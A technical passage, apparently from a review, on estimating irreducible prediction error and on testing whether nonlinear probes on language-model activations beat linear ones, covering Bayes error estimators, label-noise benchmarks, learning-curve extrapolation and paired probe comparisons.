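In simulations, Welfert and colleagues knew the true distribution, so they could estimate the approximation error from a million samples. In one test, each class consisted of three clusters placed alternately around a circle. The approximation error was about 0.126 for linear rules with a sigmoid and 0.0006 for networks with ten hidden units. But the networks needed more data. In another test with small training sets, the linear rule gave useful bounds up to 20 dimensions, while the network overfitted and its bounds became useless beyond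 seven. With 20,000 training samples, the network's bounds were close to the truth throughout.

Using validation error instead of training error avoids memorisation but adds a penalty for the network's complexity. Welfert and colleagues measured complexity by the size of the compressed weights, about 24,000 bits. With 50,000 training samples, the penalty is about 0.41, which is more than 0.25, the highest possible L\* for a yes-or-no target.

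One practical suggestion is to choose a network family rich enough to treat its approximation error as zero. This is an assumption about the conditional mean that the training data cannot confirm, because the data cannot rule out a conditional mean that is a random lookup table. The assumption holds for some known mechanisms. For example, if the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best predictor is a sigmoid of a linear function. Other estimates that assume a linear signal need less data, but they rely on the same kind of assumption.

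### Adding noise to the input

Both papers add Gaussian noise to the input, which makes the conditional mean smoother because a noisy input could have come from many original inputs, and the new conditional mean averages over them. Diaz and colleagues calculate the effect when Y is −1 or 1 with equal chance and the original input equals Y. After adding noise with standard deviation σ, the conditional mean is tanh(x/σ²), an S-shaped curve that flattens as σ grows and has a Barron constant of 1/σ².

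For a single input variable within a known range, the constant can also be bounded using the input's distribution in each class. Under some further conditions, this bound shrinks like log(σ)/σ² when the noise level σ is large. The smoothness then comes from noise the researcher added rather than from an assumption about the target. This advantage mostly disappears with many input variables, because a factor in the general bound grows exponentially with their number.

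Adding noise also changes which error is bounded. In the example where the input equals Y, L\* is zero without noise and about 0.20 with σ = 2 and the labels recoded as 0 and 1. A correct lower bound of 0.15 for the noisy input would therefore be no evidence against a perfect predictor that uses the original input. This bound is enough for the healthcare company, because attackers see only the noisy data. For a probe, the bound applies only if the probe also reads the noisy activations.

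### Testing estimators with added label noise

On real data nobody knows the true minimum, so it is hard to tell which estimator to trust. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, get around this by adding a known amount of noise. Their method, FeeBee, concerns the Bayes error R\*, the lowest possible classification error. It replaces each label, with probability ρ, by one of the C classes chosen uniformly at random. The Bayes error then becomes

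$$R^*_\rho = R^* + \rho\left(1-\frac{1}{C}-R^*\right).$$

R\* is unknown, but it lies between zero and the best published error. Substituting those two values gives a band that contains the true minimum at each noise level. For CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the best published error was 0.5%, so the true minimum at ρ = 0.5 must lie between 45% and 45.25%. FeeBee runs an estimator at many noise levels and measures how far its results fall outside the band. A score of 0 means that every result falls within the band, and random guessing scores 1.

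Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on three image datasets and three sets of text reviews. Some estimators convert the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier into a bound. Others estimate the density of each class, for example with a kernel method, which places a smooth bump at every data point. Another, based on the Henze–Penrose divergence, connects all inputs in the shortest possible tree and counts the edges that join inputs from different classes. The table gives scores for each method's lower estimates of the Bayes error, using the best settings for that method.

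| Dataset | Best published error | One neighbour | Several neighbours | Shortest tree | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.13% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.92% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| IMDB | 3.79% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| SST2 | 3.2% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Yelp | 27.8% | 0.03 | 0.00 | – | 0.20 |

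Neighbour methods did best, and the tree method was also good on images. Their errors were mostly overestimates, which is what distant neighbours would produce. Results on raw pixels were poor, so every method needed a good representation of the data, such as features from a pretrained network.

The scores are optimistic, since Renggli and colleagues chose the settings that minimised them. A user without FeeBee might instead pick the settings with the lowest estimate. That rule worsened the scores of the one-neighbour and tree methods by at most 0.01, but it worsened the several-neighbours method's score by up to 0.14 and kernel density's by up to 0.69. The scores are also less informative on Yelp, where the best published error is so high that the band is wide. The several-neighbours method scored a perfect 0.00 there although it followed the added noise badly.

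For two classes, adding label noise is a weaker test of the one-neighbour method than it seems. Let e be the share of inputs whose label differs from their nearest neighbour's. The method's lower estimate is (1 − √(1 − 2e))/2. Adding noise at level ρ multiplies 1 − 2e by (1 − ρ)² on average, which changes the estimate to (1 − ρ) times its old value plus ρ/2. The true Bayes error changes by the same formula, however wrong the original estimate was. So, apart from sampling noise, an estimate that starts inside the band stays inside it, and the test only checks whether the original estimate exceeds the best published error. On IMDB it evidently did, since a score of 0.25 corresponds to an estimate of about 16%, and the published error is 3.8%.

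Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the test to AUROC and to the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes. They note that a constant bias should be detectable at high noise levels, where the band is narrow. But the bias from distant neighbours varies with the noise level, because added noise shrinks the differences between conditional means.

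Their results also depend on the kind of noise. They compared two unbiased estimators of the best balanced error on six datasets. With FeeBee's original noise, the estimator with the larger standard error scored better on five of the six. The more precise estimator scored better on five of the six when they averaged scores over many kinds of noise. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) uses FeeBee to compare ways of correcting distorted label probabilities.

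Synthetic data allow a direct check of these estimates because the true lowest error is known. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, simulated two classes arranged as clusters or spheres, with at least 2,500 runs for each setting. Nearest-neighbour estimates were the most accurate overall. Keeping 95% of their estimation errors within a five-percentage-point range took at least 1,000 samples per class, rising to 2,500 with only four features. Some other methods were more accurate than nearest-neighbour estimates when there were more features, but they still missed that target.

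In one setting with 20 features and 1,000 samples per class, the plain nearest-neighbour error was up to 10 points above the lowest achievable error and almost never more than 0.3 points below it. Wheat and colleagues also tested a formula that converts the nearest-neighbour error into a lower bound when the sample is infinite. In the same setting, this supposed lower bound was up to 5 points above the lowest achievable error.

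Some datasets already record a probability or a share of votes for each item, so the estimate doesn't need neighbours. Ushio and colleagues use these soft labels without looking at the inputs, so their dimension doesn't matter. If the probabilities are exact, L\* is the average of m(1 − m). The best AUROC can be computed from the same probabilities, and in the three-input example it is 0.78.

Recorded probabilities may be distorted, for example if annotators saw blurred copies of the original images. If the distortion preserves their order, one ordinary label per item is enough to correct them. Ushio and colleagues sort the items by recorded probability and fit the rising step function that comes closest to the ordinary labels. For the balanced error and AUROC, the error of the resulting estimates shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3) in any dimension, so eight times the data halves it. A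 probe's scores could replace the recorded probabilities, but only if they rank inputs in the same order as the true conditional mean. Otherwise, the result can again be too high.

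## Separating a shortage of labels from a narrow function family

Suppose repeated draws give an estimate of 0.12 for L\*, and a linear probe has a held-out error of 0.20. The excess error of 0.08 may be approximation error from using only linear functions, or estimation error from having too few labels for thousands of activations. A probe in *Before the Choice* (2026) took 5,376 activations as input, and its score on a control task rose from 0.39 with about 218 training cases to 0.62 with 421 and 0.75 with 852. A researcher with only the first result could easily have blamed the activations or the type of probe.

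### How much least squares overstates the error

For ordinary least squares, there is a formula for the expected overstatement. Let p be the number of activations, n the number of labels, and σ² the mean squared error of the best linear rule. Treat that rule's residual as noise that is independent of the input. The fitted weights then differ from the best ones by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀe, where X holds the training activations and e the training residuals. For a new input x, this adds σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x to the expected squared error. If the activations are Gaussian with covariance Σ, (XᵀX)⁻¹ averages Σ⁻¹/(n − p − 1) and xᵀΣ⁻¹x averages p. So

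$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}] = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

Holler's sample sizes, given earlier, follow from the same formula. The covariance cancels out of this formula, so 1,000 highly correlated activations inflate the error as much as 1,000 independent ones.

With p = 1,000 and n = 5,000, the factor is 1.25, so a test error of 0.20 corresponds to 0.16 for the best linear rule. Half of the probe's 0.08 excess error is therefore estimation error, and the other half is approximation error. Without this correction, a researcher might attribute all of the excess error to the linear family.

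The inflation grows quickly as n approaches p. The table assumes 4,096 activations and a best linear rule with an error of 0.16.

| Labels | Factor | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.54 | 0.886 |
| 10,000 | 1.69 | 0.271 |
| 20,000 | 1.26 | 0.201 |
| 50,000 | 1.09 | 0.174 |
| 100,000 | 1.04 | 0.167 |

If half the labels are 1, always guessing one half gives a squared error of 0.25. With 10,000 labels, the fitted probe does worse than that, even though the best linear rule explains 36% of the variance. In general, least squares beats a constant guess only if the best linear rule has an R² above about p/n, the number of features divided by the number of labels, which is 41% here.

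Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, gives a version of the formula that does not require Gaussian inputs. It uses the leverage of each training case, h, which measures how strongly the case's own label affects its fitted value and depends only on the inputs. If the noise has constant variance and the conditional mean is linear, the expected leave-one-out error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}\right).$$

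Dividing the measured leave-one-out error by the bracket gives an estimate of σ². If every case has the same leverage, the sum divided by n is (p + 1)/(n − p − 1), where the extra 1 is for the intercept. Uneven leverage always makes this value larger. In Tipton's examples with 100 cases and 10 predictors, skewed predictors raised it by about a third, and predictors that were both skewed and correlated raised it by about 80%. In a published study that predicted personality from smartphone behaviour, most predictors were heavily skewed, and the value was more than five times what even leverage would give. A few extreme activations could have the same effect on a probe.

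Both formulas are approximate for yes-or-no labels, whose variance depends on the input, and for a curved conditional mean. With many Gaussian activations the discrepancy should be small, because xᵀΣ⁻¹x is nearly the same for every input (within about 4% when p is 1,000), so no input has much more influence than another. The usual penalty on large weights matters more because it can reduce the inflation far below what these formulas predict.

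### Estimating the best linear error without finding the best rule

Finding the best linear rule requires estimating p weights. The rule's error is a single number, and Kong and Valiant (2019) show in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* that estimating it takes far fewer labels than estimating the weights.

Rescale the activations so that they are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and rescale the labels to mean zero and variance one. The weights of the best linear rule are then w = E[Yx], and the rule explains a share |w|² of the variance. For two different cases,

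$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2\,(x_1\cdot x_2)] = \mathbb{E}[Y_1x_1]\cdot\mathbb{E}[Y_2x_2] = |w|^2 .$$

The product is positive on average if cases with similar activations tend to have similar labels. Multiplying independent quantities avoids bias from noise, as it does with two draws for one input. Kong and Valiant estimate the error of the best linear rule by averaging this product over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of cases and subtracting that average from the variance of the labels.

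Estimating |w|² takes fewer labels than estimating w because of how noise adds up over coordinates. The simplest estimate of w is the average of Yx, which has a noise variance of about 1/n in each of its p coordinates. With 4,096 activations and 1,000 labels, the total is about 4.1, whereas |w|² is at most 1, so these weights would be nearly useless for prediction. The squared length of this average is a sum of products between pairs of cases. Leaving out each case's product with itself removes the noise's average contribution and leaves only its random fluctuation, which has a standard deviation of about √(2p)/n if the labels are pure noise. That is 0.09 with 1,000 labels and 0.018 with 5,000, even though least squares with 5,000 labels has more than five times the error of the best linear rule.

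The number of labels therefore has to grow in proportion to √p rather than p. The constant factor also matters, because when p = 4,096, √p is 64, and the standard deviation with 64 labels would be 1.4. No method can work with fewer than some constant times √p labels, because below that a strong linear signal is indistinguishable from pure noise.

This result allows any relation between labels and activations, as long as their fourth moments are bounded, so it covers yes-or-no labels and curved conditional means. It requires a known covariance to rescale the activations, which can be estimated from unlabelled text. Estimating the covariance within a relative error ε takes a number of texts proportional to p/ε², where p is the number of activations. For 4,096 activations and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 400,000 texts. The remaining error adds a term of order ε to the result.

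If the covariance is unknown, the plain product gives too little weight to directions in which the activations vary little. A direction with variance 0.01 contributes only a hundredth of the variance it explains. Kong and Valiant correct this by combining the plain product with longer ones, such as Y₁(x₁·x₂)(x₂·x₃)Y₃, which weights each direction by the square of its variance. A suitable combination gives nearly equal weight to all directions above some minimum variance.

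The guarantee for this method is weaker:

- The labels must be a linear function of the activations plus independent noise, which excludes yes-or-no labels.
- The weights and the covariance must have known limits. Otherwise directions with tiny variance could carry the whole signal, and no method would work with fewer than a constant times p labels.
- If some directions may have almost no variance, an error of ε requires about p^(1−√ε) labels. For ε = 0.01, that is p^0.9, so the saving is small.

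Kong and Valiant tested the method on 150,000 wine reviews, predicting each wine's score from word vectors of its tasting notes. They used the large unlabelled set to partly rescale the features and dropped the 5% or 10% of directions with the least variance, leaving 1,950 features in one version and 9,000 in another. Even with fewer labels than features, the estimates were close to the true values, which were known from the full dataset. Activations probably need the same rescaling, since Kong and Valiant note that many real datasets have much of their signal in low-variance directions.

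Subtracting the estimated best linear error from a linear probe's held-out error gives the probe's estimation error, whatever penalty it used. The method also works for rules that are linear in nonlinear features. For example, 100 principal directions of the activations have 5,150 linear, squared and product terms. With 2,000 labels, too few for least squares on these features, the approximate standard error √(2p)/n is 0.05. The actual standard error would be somewhat higher, because products of activations have more extreme values. A researcher could therefore estimate what a quadratic rule would gain before having enough labels to fit one.

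The method does not carry over to classification error for arbitrary labels. It is NP-hard even to distinguish data on which some linear classifier is 99% accurate from data on which none exceeds 51%. Kong and Valiant can estimate the error from about √p labels if the inputs are Gaussian with known covariance, the two classes are equally common, and the chance of each label is a sigmoid of a linear function.

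### The limits-to-learning gap

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) starts from a fitted predictor's held-out error and corrects it for noise in the training labels. Its main example is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty z on the squared coefficients. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs and z. If the labels vary around their conditional mean with variance L\*, independently of the inputs, the noise in the training labels adds L\* times the sum of the squared weights to the expected error.

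The limits-to-learning gap 𝓛 is the average of that sum over the test inputs. For ridge regression,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Psi_{\text{test}}\,\Psi\,(zI+\Psi)^{-2}\right),$$

where Ψ and Ψ_test are the averages of xxᵀ over the training and test inputs. No labels enter the formula. The predictor also has an error from shrinking its weights and from any curvature it cannot fit, but that error cannot be negative. In large samples, therefore,

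$$L^* \le \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(f)}{1+\mathcal{L}}, \qquad R^2_* \ge \frac{R^2(f)+\mathcal{L}}{1+\mathcal{L}},$$

where R²\_\* is the highest R² that any predictor could reach. With no penalty and Gaussian activations, 𝓛 averages p/(n − p − 1), which gives the same factor of 1.25 for 1,000 activations and 5,000 labels. A held-out error of 0.20 then shows that L\* is at most 0.16. If Var(Y) is 0.25, the probe's R² is 0.20 and the lower bound on the highest possible R² is 0.36. Even a probe that does worse than a constant guess can be informative. An R² of −0.5 with a gap of 1 implies that at least 25% of the variance is predictable.

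The bound compares the probe with the conditional mean, not with the best linear rule. It can prove that the activations contain signal the probe does not use, but not whether more labels or a richer function family would recover it. In the example, L\* might be 0.16 and the conditional mean linear, and enough labels would then remove the whole excess error of 0.04. L\* might instead be 0.10 and the conditional mean curved, and a linear probe would then keep some of the 0.10 excess error however many labels it was trained on.

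Chen and colleagues applied the bound to monthly US financial data. They trained models with up to 20,000 random nonlinear features on only 684 months, from 1933 to 1989, and tested them on 1990 to 2024. The table compares their 95% lower bounds with the best R² any of their models reached. Each bound is the higher of the results for two feature types.

| Target | Lower bound on highest possible R² | Best R² reached |
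|---|---|---|
| Stock market excess return | 19% | 2% |
| Dividend–price ratio | 33% | 2% |
| Dividend payout ratio | 67% | 42% |
| Default yield spread | 27% | 14% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 10% |
| Term spread | 0% | 8% |

A nonlinear model reached the bound for the Treasury bill rate, but no model came close for market returns or the dividend–price ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that those two targets may need other kinds of model, or that the sample may be too small for any model to learn the pattern. The same result could occur if the noise assumption is wrong. The paper reports the highest bound found across many feature counts, so its stated 95% confidence is too high.

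Yes-or-no labels break the assumption that noise is independent of the inputs. Suppose half of all cases are one common prompt whose outcome is a fair coin flip, and the other half are rare prompts that each always have the same outcome. L\* is then 0.125. A predictor that fits a separate average for each prompt, using thousands of labels for the common prompt and two for each rare one, is almost exactly right, so its held-out error is also 0.125. Each prediction for a rare prompt gives its two labels a weight of one half, so the squared weights sum to one half for rare prompts and almost zero for the common one. The average of these sums over all cases is 0.25, and the formula therefore gives an upper bound of 0.10 on L\*, which is below the true value. The false bound suggests that the predictor is missing signal when it is already as good as possible.

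The formula is wrong here because the labels with the most influence on predictions have the least noise. If noise and influence are unrelated, the formula may still be approximately right for 0/1 labels, but it no longer provides a proof. The published confidence interval also assumes that the noise has the same third and fourth moments as a Gaussian, which rules out 0/1 labels. Probes with a sigmoid need a further approximation because their predictions are not weighted sums of the labels.

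### Extrapolated learning curves

A more common approach is to train the same kind of probe on increasing numbers of labels and fit a curve such as

$$\text{error}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}.$$

The constant c is the estimated error with unlimited labels. It applies to only one function family and training method, though many papers call it the irreducible error. For a linear probe under squared error, c estimates the error of the best linear rule, which is L\* plus the approximation error. A penalty that stays fixed as labels increase can raise c further. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits this curve to seven points for each dataset and model pair, so two models on the same data can have different constants even though L\* is the same for both.

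*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) contains an example of a floor that is not L\*. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models with 32 to a million labels. One task was to distinguish true statements from false ones, such as statements about which branch of the military a person served in. The text determines these labels, so a perfect predictor exists, apart from labelling mistakes. With a million labels, a probe that reads all layers still had an error (1 − AUROC) of 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 on the largest. The learning curves had nearly levelled off, at a level that depended on the model and the type of probe.

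The data also only weakly determine c, because a higher floor with a faster decline can look almost the same as a lower floor with a slower one. The table compares 0.16 + 0.08(n/1,000)^(−0.5) with 0.10 + 0.138(n/1,000)^(−0.224).

| Labels | Curve with floor 0.16 | Curve with floor 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.240 | 0.238 |
| 2,000 | 0.217 | 0.218 |
| 4,000 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 8,000 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
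| 100,000 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Unlimited | 0.160 | 0.100 |

Up to 8,000 labels, the curves differ by at most 0.002, less than the usual sampling noise. If repeated draws give an estimate of 0.10 for L\*, the approximation error is 0.06 under one curve and zero under the other. A researcher with these four measurements could not tell whether the probe needed more labels or a richer function family.

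In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same problem in curves that predict the loss of language models from the scale of training. On synthetic data, two curves were both within 1% of the best possible fit, but at 300 times the largest scale in the data, they differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four published sets of training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146. Convergence of the fitting software is therefore no evidence that c is accurate. For curves with three parameters, Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm finds the full range of predictions from near-optimal fits, typically within minutes. Reporting that range for c would be more informative than reporting a single value.

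If c were known, the rest of the curve could be fitted as a straight line relating the logarithm of error minus c to the logarithm of n, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out. Repeated draws estimate L\*, which is only a lower limit for c, but for a linear probe the products of labels described above could supply c. *Small-Scale Experiments* also shows that measurement errors at the ends of the range distort an extrapolation most, so it makes sense to repeat the training runs with the fewest and the most labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends leaving out some of the larger runs and checking whether the fitted curve predicts them. This is a good test of predictions at similar sizes, but a curve can pass it and still have the wrong value of c.

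Wu and Wei tested whether extrapolation leads to good decisions. In each of 45 cases, a researcher had to choose between collecting more labels for the current language model and switching to a larger one to reach a target error. One option always cost at least twice as much as the other. Extrapolating the current model's own learning curve identified the cheaper option in only 40% of cases, no better than chance. Curves fitted jointly to several smaller models of the same family identified it in 73%. The joint fits work because related models have similar curves. They don't necessarily carry over to new settings, since the fitted constants differed between tasks, model families and types of probe.

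The same experiments show why a comparison at one sample size can mislead. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Wu and Wei compared a linear probe on one layer at the last token with the larger probe that reads every layer at every token. The small probe was better below about 9,100 labels, and the large one was better above that. A researcher with 5,000 labels would have concluded that the extra activations and weights did not help. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small pilot study to estimate how many more samples are needed to distinguish two probes. This requires much less extrapolation than estimating the error a probe would reach with unlimited labels.

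## Testing whether a richer probe does better

The most direct test is to train a richer probe, usually a small neural network, and compare its error on new cases with the linear probe's. A lower error proves that the fitted linear probe can be improved on, but a better probe may still exist even if this one shows no gain.

### A paired comparison

A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Split the cases into training, validation and test sets, keeping everything from one problem or conversation in the same set.
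2. Train both kinds of probe on the same training set.
3. Choose each probe's settings on the validation set, including the layer, the penalty and the point at which training stops. Judge them by the loss that the final comparison will use, and search equally hard for both probes.
4. For each test case, subtract the richer probe's loss from the linear probe's loss.
5. Average these differences and calculate a confidence interval for the average.

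For squared error, with a linear probe f and a richer probe g, the difference on one case is

$$D = (Y-f)^2-(Y-g)^2 = (g-f)(2Y-f-g).$$

Let D be the squared error of probe f minus the squared error of probe g on the same test case. The average of D estimates MSE(f) − MSE(g), and if the test cases are independent, its standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by √n. Using the same cases for both probes helps because D is close to zero wherever they predict nearly the same thing, however noisy the label is. If labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square difference between the two probes' predictions is 0.05, the standard error with 1,000 test cases is at most 0.0032.

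In the three-input example, the best linear rule has an error of 0.225 and the curve through all three points has an error of 0.18. If both probes are scored on the same 1,000 test cases, the paired difference of 0.045 has a standard error of 0.0050. If each probe had its own 1,000 test cases, the standard error would be 0.0078, and reducing it to 0.0050 would take 2.4 times as many cases.

Using the test set for any of the choices in step 3 can badly distort the result. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. For one attention-based probe, the version they kept had a test loss of 0.035. The lowest test loss among the 100 versions was 0.018, so choosing on the test set would have nearly halved the reported loss. The same applies to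 the choice of layer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes a sound protocol, which selects the best layer for each probe on one validation set and uses that layer for every test set.

An interval calculated this way treats both probes as fixed, which is enough to show that a particular linear probe has room for improvement. Showing that networks generally beat linear probes on a task also requires retraining both on several samples and from several starting points.

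### False gains in an audit of routing probes

Researchers often train one probe to predict a model's mistakes from its confidence, and another to predict them from its confidence and routing signals together. Routing signals record how the model directed its computation, for example which of its specialised parts it used. If the second probe does better, researchers may conclude that routing contains information about mistakes that confidence lacks. Liang and colleagues studied image classifiers that produce routing signals, and measured how often such comparisons go wrong when the right answer is known.

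For each of six models, Liang and colleagues kept the real confidence and routing values of 5,000 images but replaced the labels. They fitted a logistic function on 5,000 other images to predict the chance of "correct" from confidence alone, froze it, and used it to draw each new label at random. Because the new labels depended only on confidence, routing could add no information about them beyond what confidence gave.

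With 100 sets of labels per model, there were 600 evaluations. Each compared a probe given confidence and routing with a probe of the same size given confidence and zeros in place of routing. Liang and colleagues counted a gain if the 95% intervals for the improvement in log loss and in Brier score both lay above zero. Logistic regression showed a gain in none of the 600 evaluations, while a network with one hidden layer of 64 units showed a gain in 308 of them.

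These false gains came from the choice of checkpoint. A network trains in epochs, which are passes through the training data, and the software keeps the weights from the epoch that did best on validation data. When early stopping is on, scikit-learn's standard neural network classifier selects the epoch by validation accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each prediction falls, so it treats 0.51 and 0.95 the same and can peak long before the probabilities are right.

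To isolate this effect, Liang and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs and compared two checkpoints from the same run, one chosen by accuracy and one by log loss. On average, the accuracy checkpoint came at epoch 18 for the probe without routing and epoch 37 for the probe with it. The log-loss checkpoint came at epochs 56 and 42, respectively. At the accuracy checkpoint, the log loss of the probe without routing was 0.0264 nats above that of the function that generated the labels (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). At the log-loss checkpoint, the gap was only 0.0007 nats. Routing had looked useful mainly because the checkpoint for the probe without it had been taken too early in training.

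| Experiment | False gains, checkpoint chosen by accuracy | False gains, checkpoint chosen by log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scikit-learn network, both checkpoints from the same run | 50 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Separately written network | 83 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Random noise in place of routing | 80 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| All network evaluations, with four choices of output features | 528 of 1,920 | 0 of 1,920 |

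In a comparison of a linear probe with a network, the same mistake would probably have the opposite effect. Logistic regression has no checkpoint to choose, so the mistake would worsen only the network's log loss, which could hide a real gain from using the network.

### Small signals that the repaired test missed

A test that never produces false positives may also miss real gains. Liang and colleagues therefore planted signals of known strength in the extra inputs. One was about 0.005 nats, roughly what a probe gains from a clue that moves a probability from 0.5 to 0.45 or 0.55. With checkpoints chosen by log loss, the comparison detected this signal in 0 of 20 trials in each of two settings, and a signal twice as strong in at most 1 of 20. At 0.005 nats, the probes that received the signal did slightly worse on average than those without it.

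Estimation error is a likely reason. In logistic regression without a penalty, each extra weight raises the expected log loss by about 1/(2n) nats, where n is the number of training cases. One of the two settings had 22 routing inputs and 4,000 training cases, so even a linear probe's loss would rise by about 0.003 nats, over half of the reduction the signal could provide. The network had 64 extra weights for each of those inputs. Liang and colleagues do not separate estimation error from the effects of the penalty and of imperfect optimisation.

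They also tried a conditional permutation test, which handles this problem better. The test first estimates how routing depends on the model's outputs. It then reassigns the routing values among the images 79 times, roughly preserving this dependence but breaking any further link with the labels, and retrains the probe each time. If the probe with the real routing has a lower loss than nearly all the others, routing probably carries information. The extra inputs raise the loss of all 80 probes equally, so the test can detect a signal even when it is too weak to improve predictions.

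This test detected the 0.005-nat signal in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other, with one false alarm in 40 trials without a signal. A version with logistic regression detected it in at least 191 of 200 trials. However, the test is only as reliable as its estimate of how routing depends on the outputs, and on real labels some of its positive results disappeared under other reasonable estimates.

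Before reporting that a network offers no gain, researchers can test the comparison by planting a nonlinear signal of the size that would matter. If the comparison cannot detect the planted signal, its failure to detect a natural one is weak evidence that none exists.

### A gain from a feature that adds nothing

A gain that would persist with unlimited data does not have to come from new information. In Liang and colleagues' example, mentioned earlier, O is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the chance of success is 0.731 when O is −1 or 1 and 0.5 when O is 0. The added feature, R = O², is calculated from O, so it contains no new information.

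Given O alone, a linear probe with a sigmoid outputs σ(aO + b). The chances of success are the same at −1 and 1, so slopes a and −a have the same expected log loss. The loss is also convex in the slope, so a slope of zero, halfway between them, has a loss no higher than either. The best probe therefore ignores O and always predicts the average chance, 0.654. With R as a second input, the probe can output σ(R), which is the true chance of success at all three values of O.

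| Linear probe's input | Best prediction | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Always 0.654 | 0.645 | 0.226 |
| O and O² | 0.731, 0.5 and 0.731 | 0.619 | 0.214 |

The gain of 0.026 nats is the approximation error of linear probes on O, and adding R removes it. A small network can remove this error without R, because two hidden units can compute |O|, which equals O² at these three values. R helps even when it isn't an exact copy of O². With uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 added to R, the linear probe still gains 0.019 nats.

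The example cannot explain the 308 false gains, because the true chance in those evaluations was a logistic function of confidence. Even the linear family contained that function, so all the error in these evaluations came from fitting.

### Probes that miss the best member of their family

A trained probe can also do worse than another predictor in its own family. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a case where a better predictor in the family was known. They trained small networks to store many on/off features in fewer activations (an overcomplete code), usually with twice as many features as activations. Each network's output layer, a linear map followed by a threshold, has to recover which features are on.

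Borobia and colleagues then trained linear probes to do the same job from the same activations. They used 8,192 training examples, tried three loss functions and six penalty strengths, and selected a probe using validation data. In networks with 400 activations, the network's own output layer could reliably recover the exact set of active features when that set had about two more features than the selected probe could handle.

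The output layer's linear map is a linear probe, so the family contained a solution at least as good. To check whether validation data could have revealed it, Borobia and colleagues scored that map on the validation measure they had used to select the probe. The output layer scored higher than the selected probe in all 80 networks that had at least 100 activations and were trained with a fourth-power loss. The selected probe scored higher in each of 90 untrained networks, so the check does not simply favour output layers.

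They leave open why the search failed. The optimiser and the grid of settings may have been too coarse, or the training losses may reach their minimum at a different map from the one that recovers the most sets exactly. In the second case, better optimisation would not help, and the best probe in the family by squared error could still recover fewer sets exactly than another member. The result therefore shows that a carefully selected probe can miss a better member of its family, but not that this would happen with a probe trained and judged by the same loss. The networks were also tiny compared with language models.

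On language models, poor settings alone can have larger effects than the choice between linear and nonlinear probes:

- In *Refit the Probe* (2026), too strong a penalty reduced a linear probe's accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418, even with 64,000 training examples. Replacing well-tuned linear probes with networks gained at most 0.75 percentage points.
- Kramár and colleagues compared probes on public datasets with activations from Gemma-2 9B. Their own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, against 0.944 for logistic regression from earlier work. They blame training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Their attention probe reached 0.975, so its apparent gain is 0.16 over the first baseline and 0.03 over the second.
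- In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), an older two-layer network for detecting hallucinations scored 0.919, below the 0.952 of a well-regularised logistic regression. A newly trained network came within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine conditions.

### Networks and linear probes on the same activations

When both probes read the same activations and have reasonable settings, the differences are usually small. Besides the hallucination comparison just mentioned, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared probes on three models stored at reduced precision. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) replaced the linear probes in safety filters with neural networks. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared probes on students' maths mistakes, using the Eedi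 and ConceptKT datasets. Two papers report Brier scores, the measure closest to the errors discussed here. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's answers to factual questions were right, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) used them to predict how far to trust a model's judgements.

| Target | Comparisons | Measure | Network compared with linear probe |
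|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, reduced-precision models | 12 | AUROC | Within 0.01 |
| Safety filters | 9 | AUROC | Within 0.008 |
| Misconceptions, Eedi | 12 | Macro-F1 | Worse in 11, by up to 0.024 |
| Concepts, ConceptKT (15,384 cases) | 12 | Macro-F1 | Better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 |
| Right answers, TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 1 | Brier | 0.082 against 0.081 (worse) |
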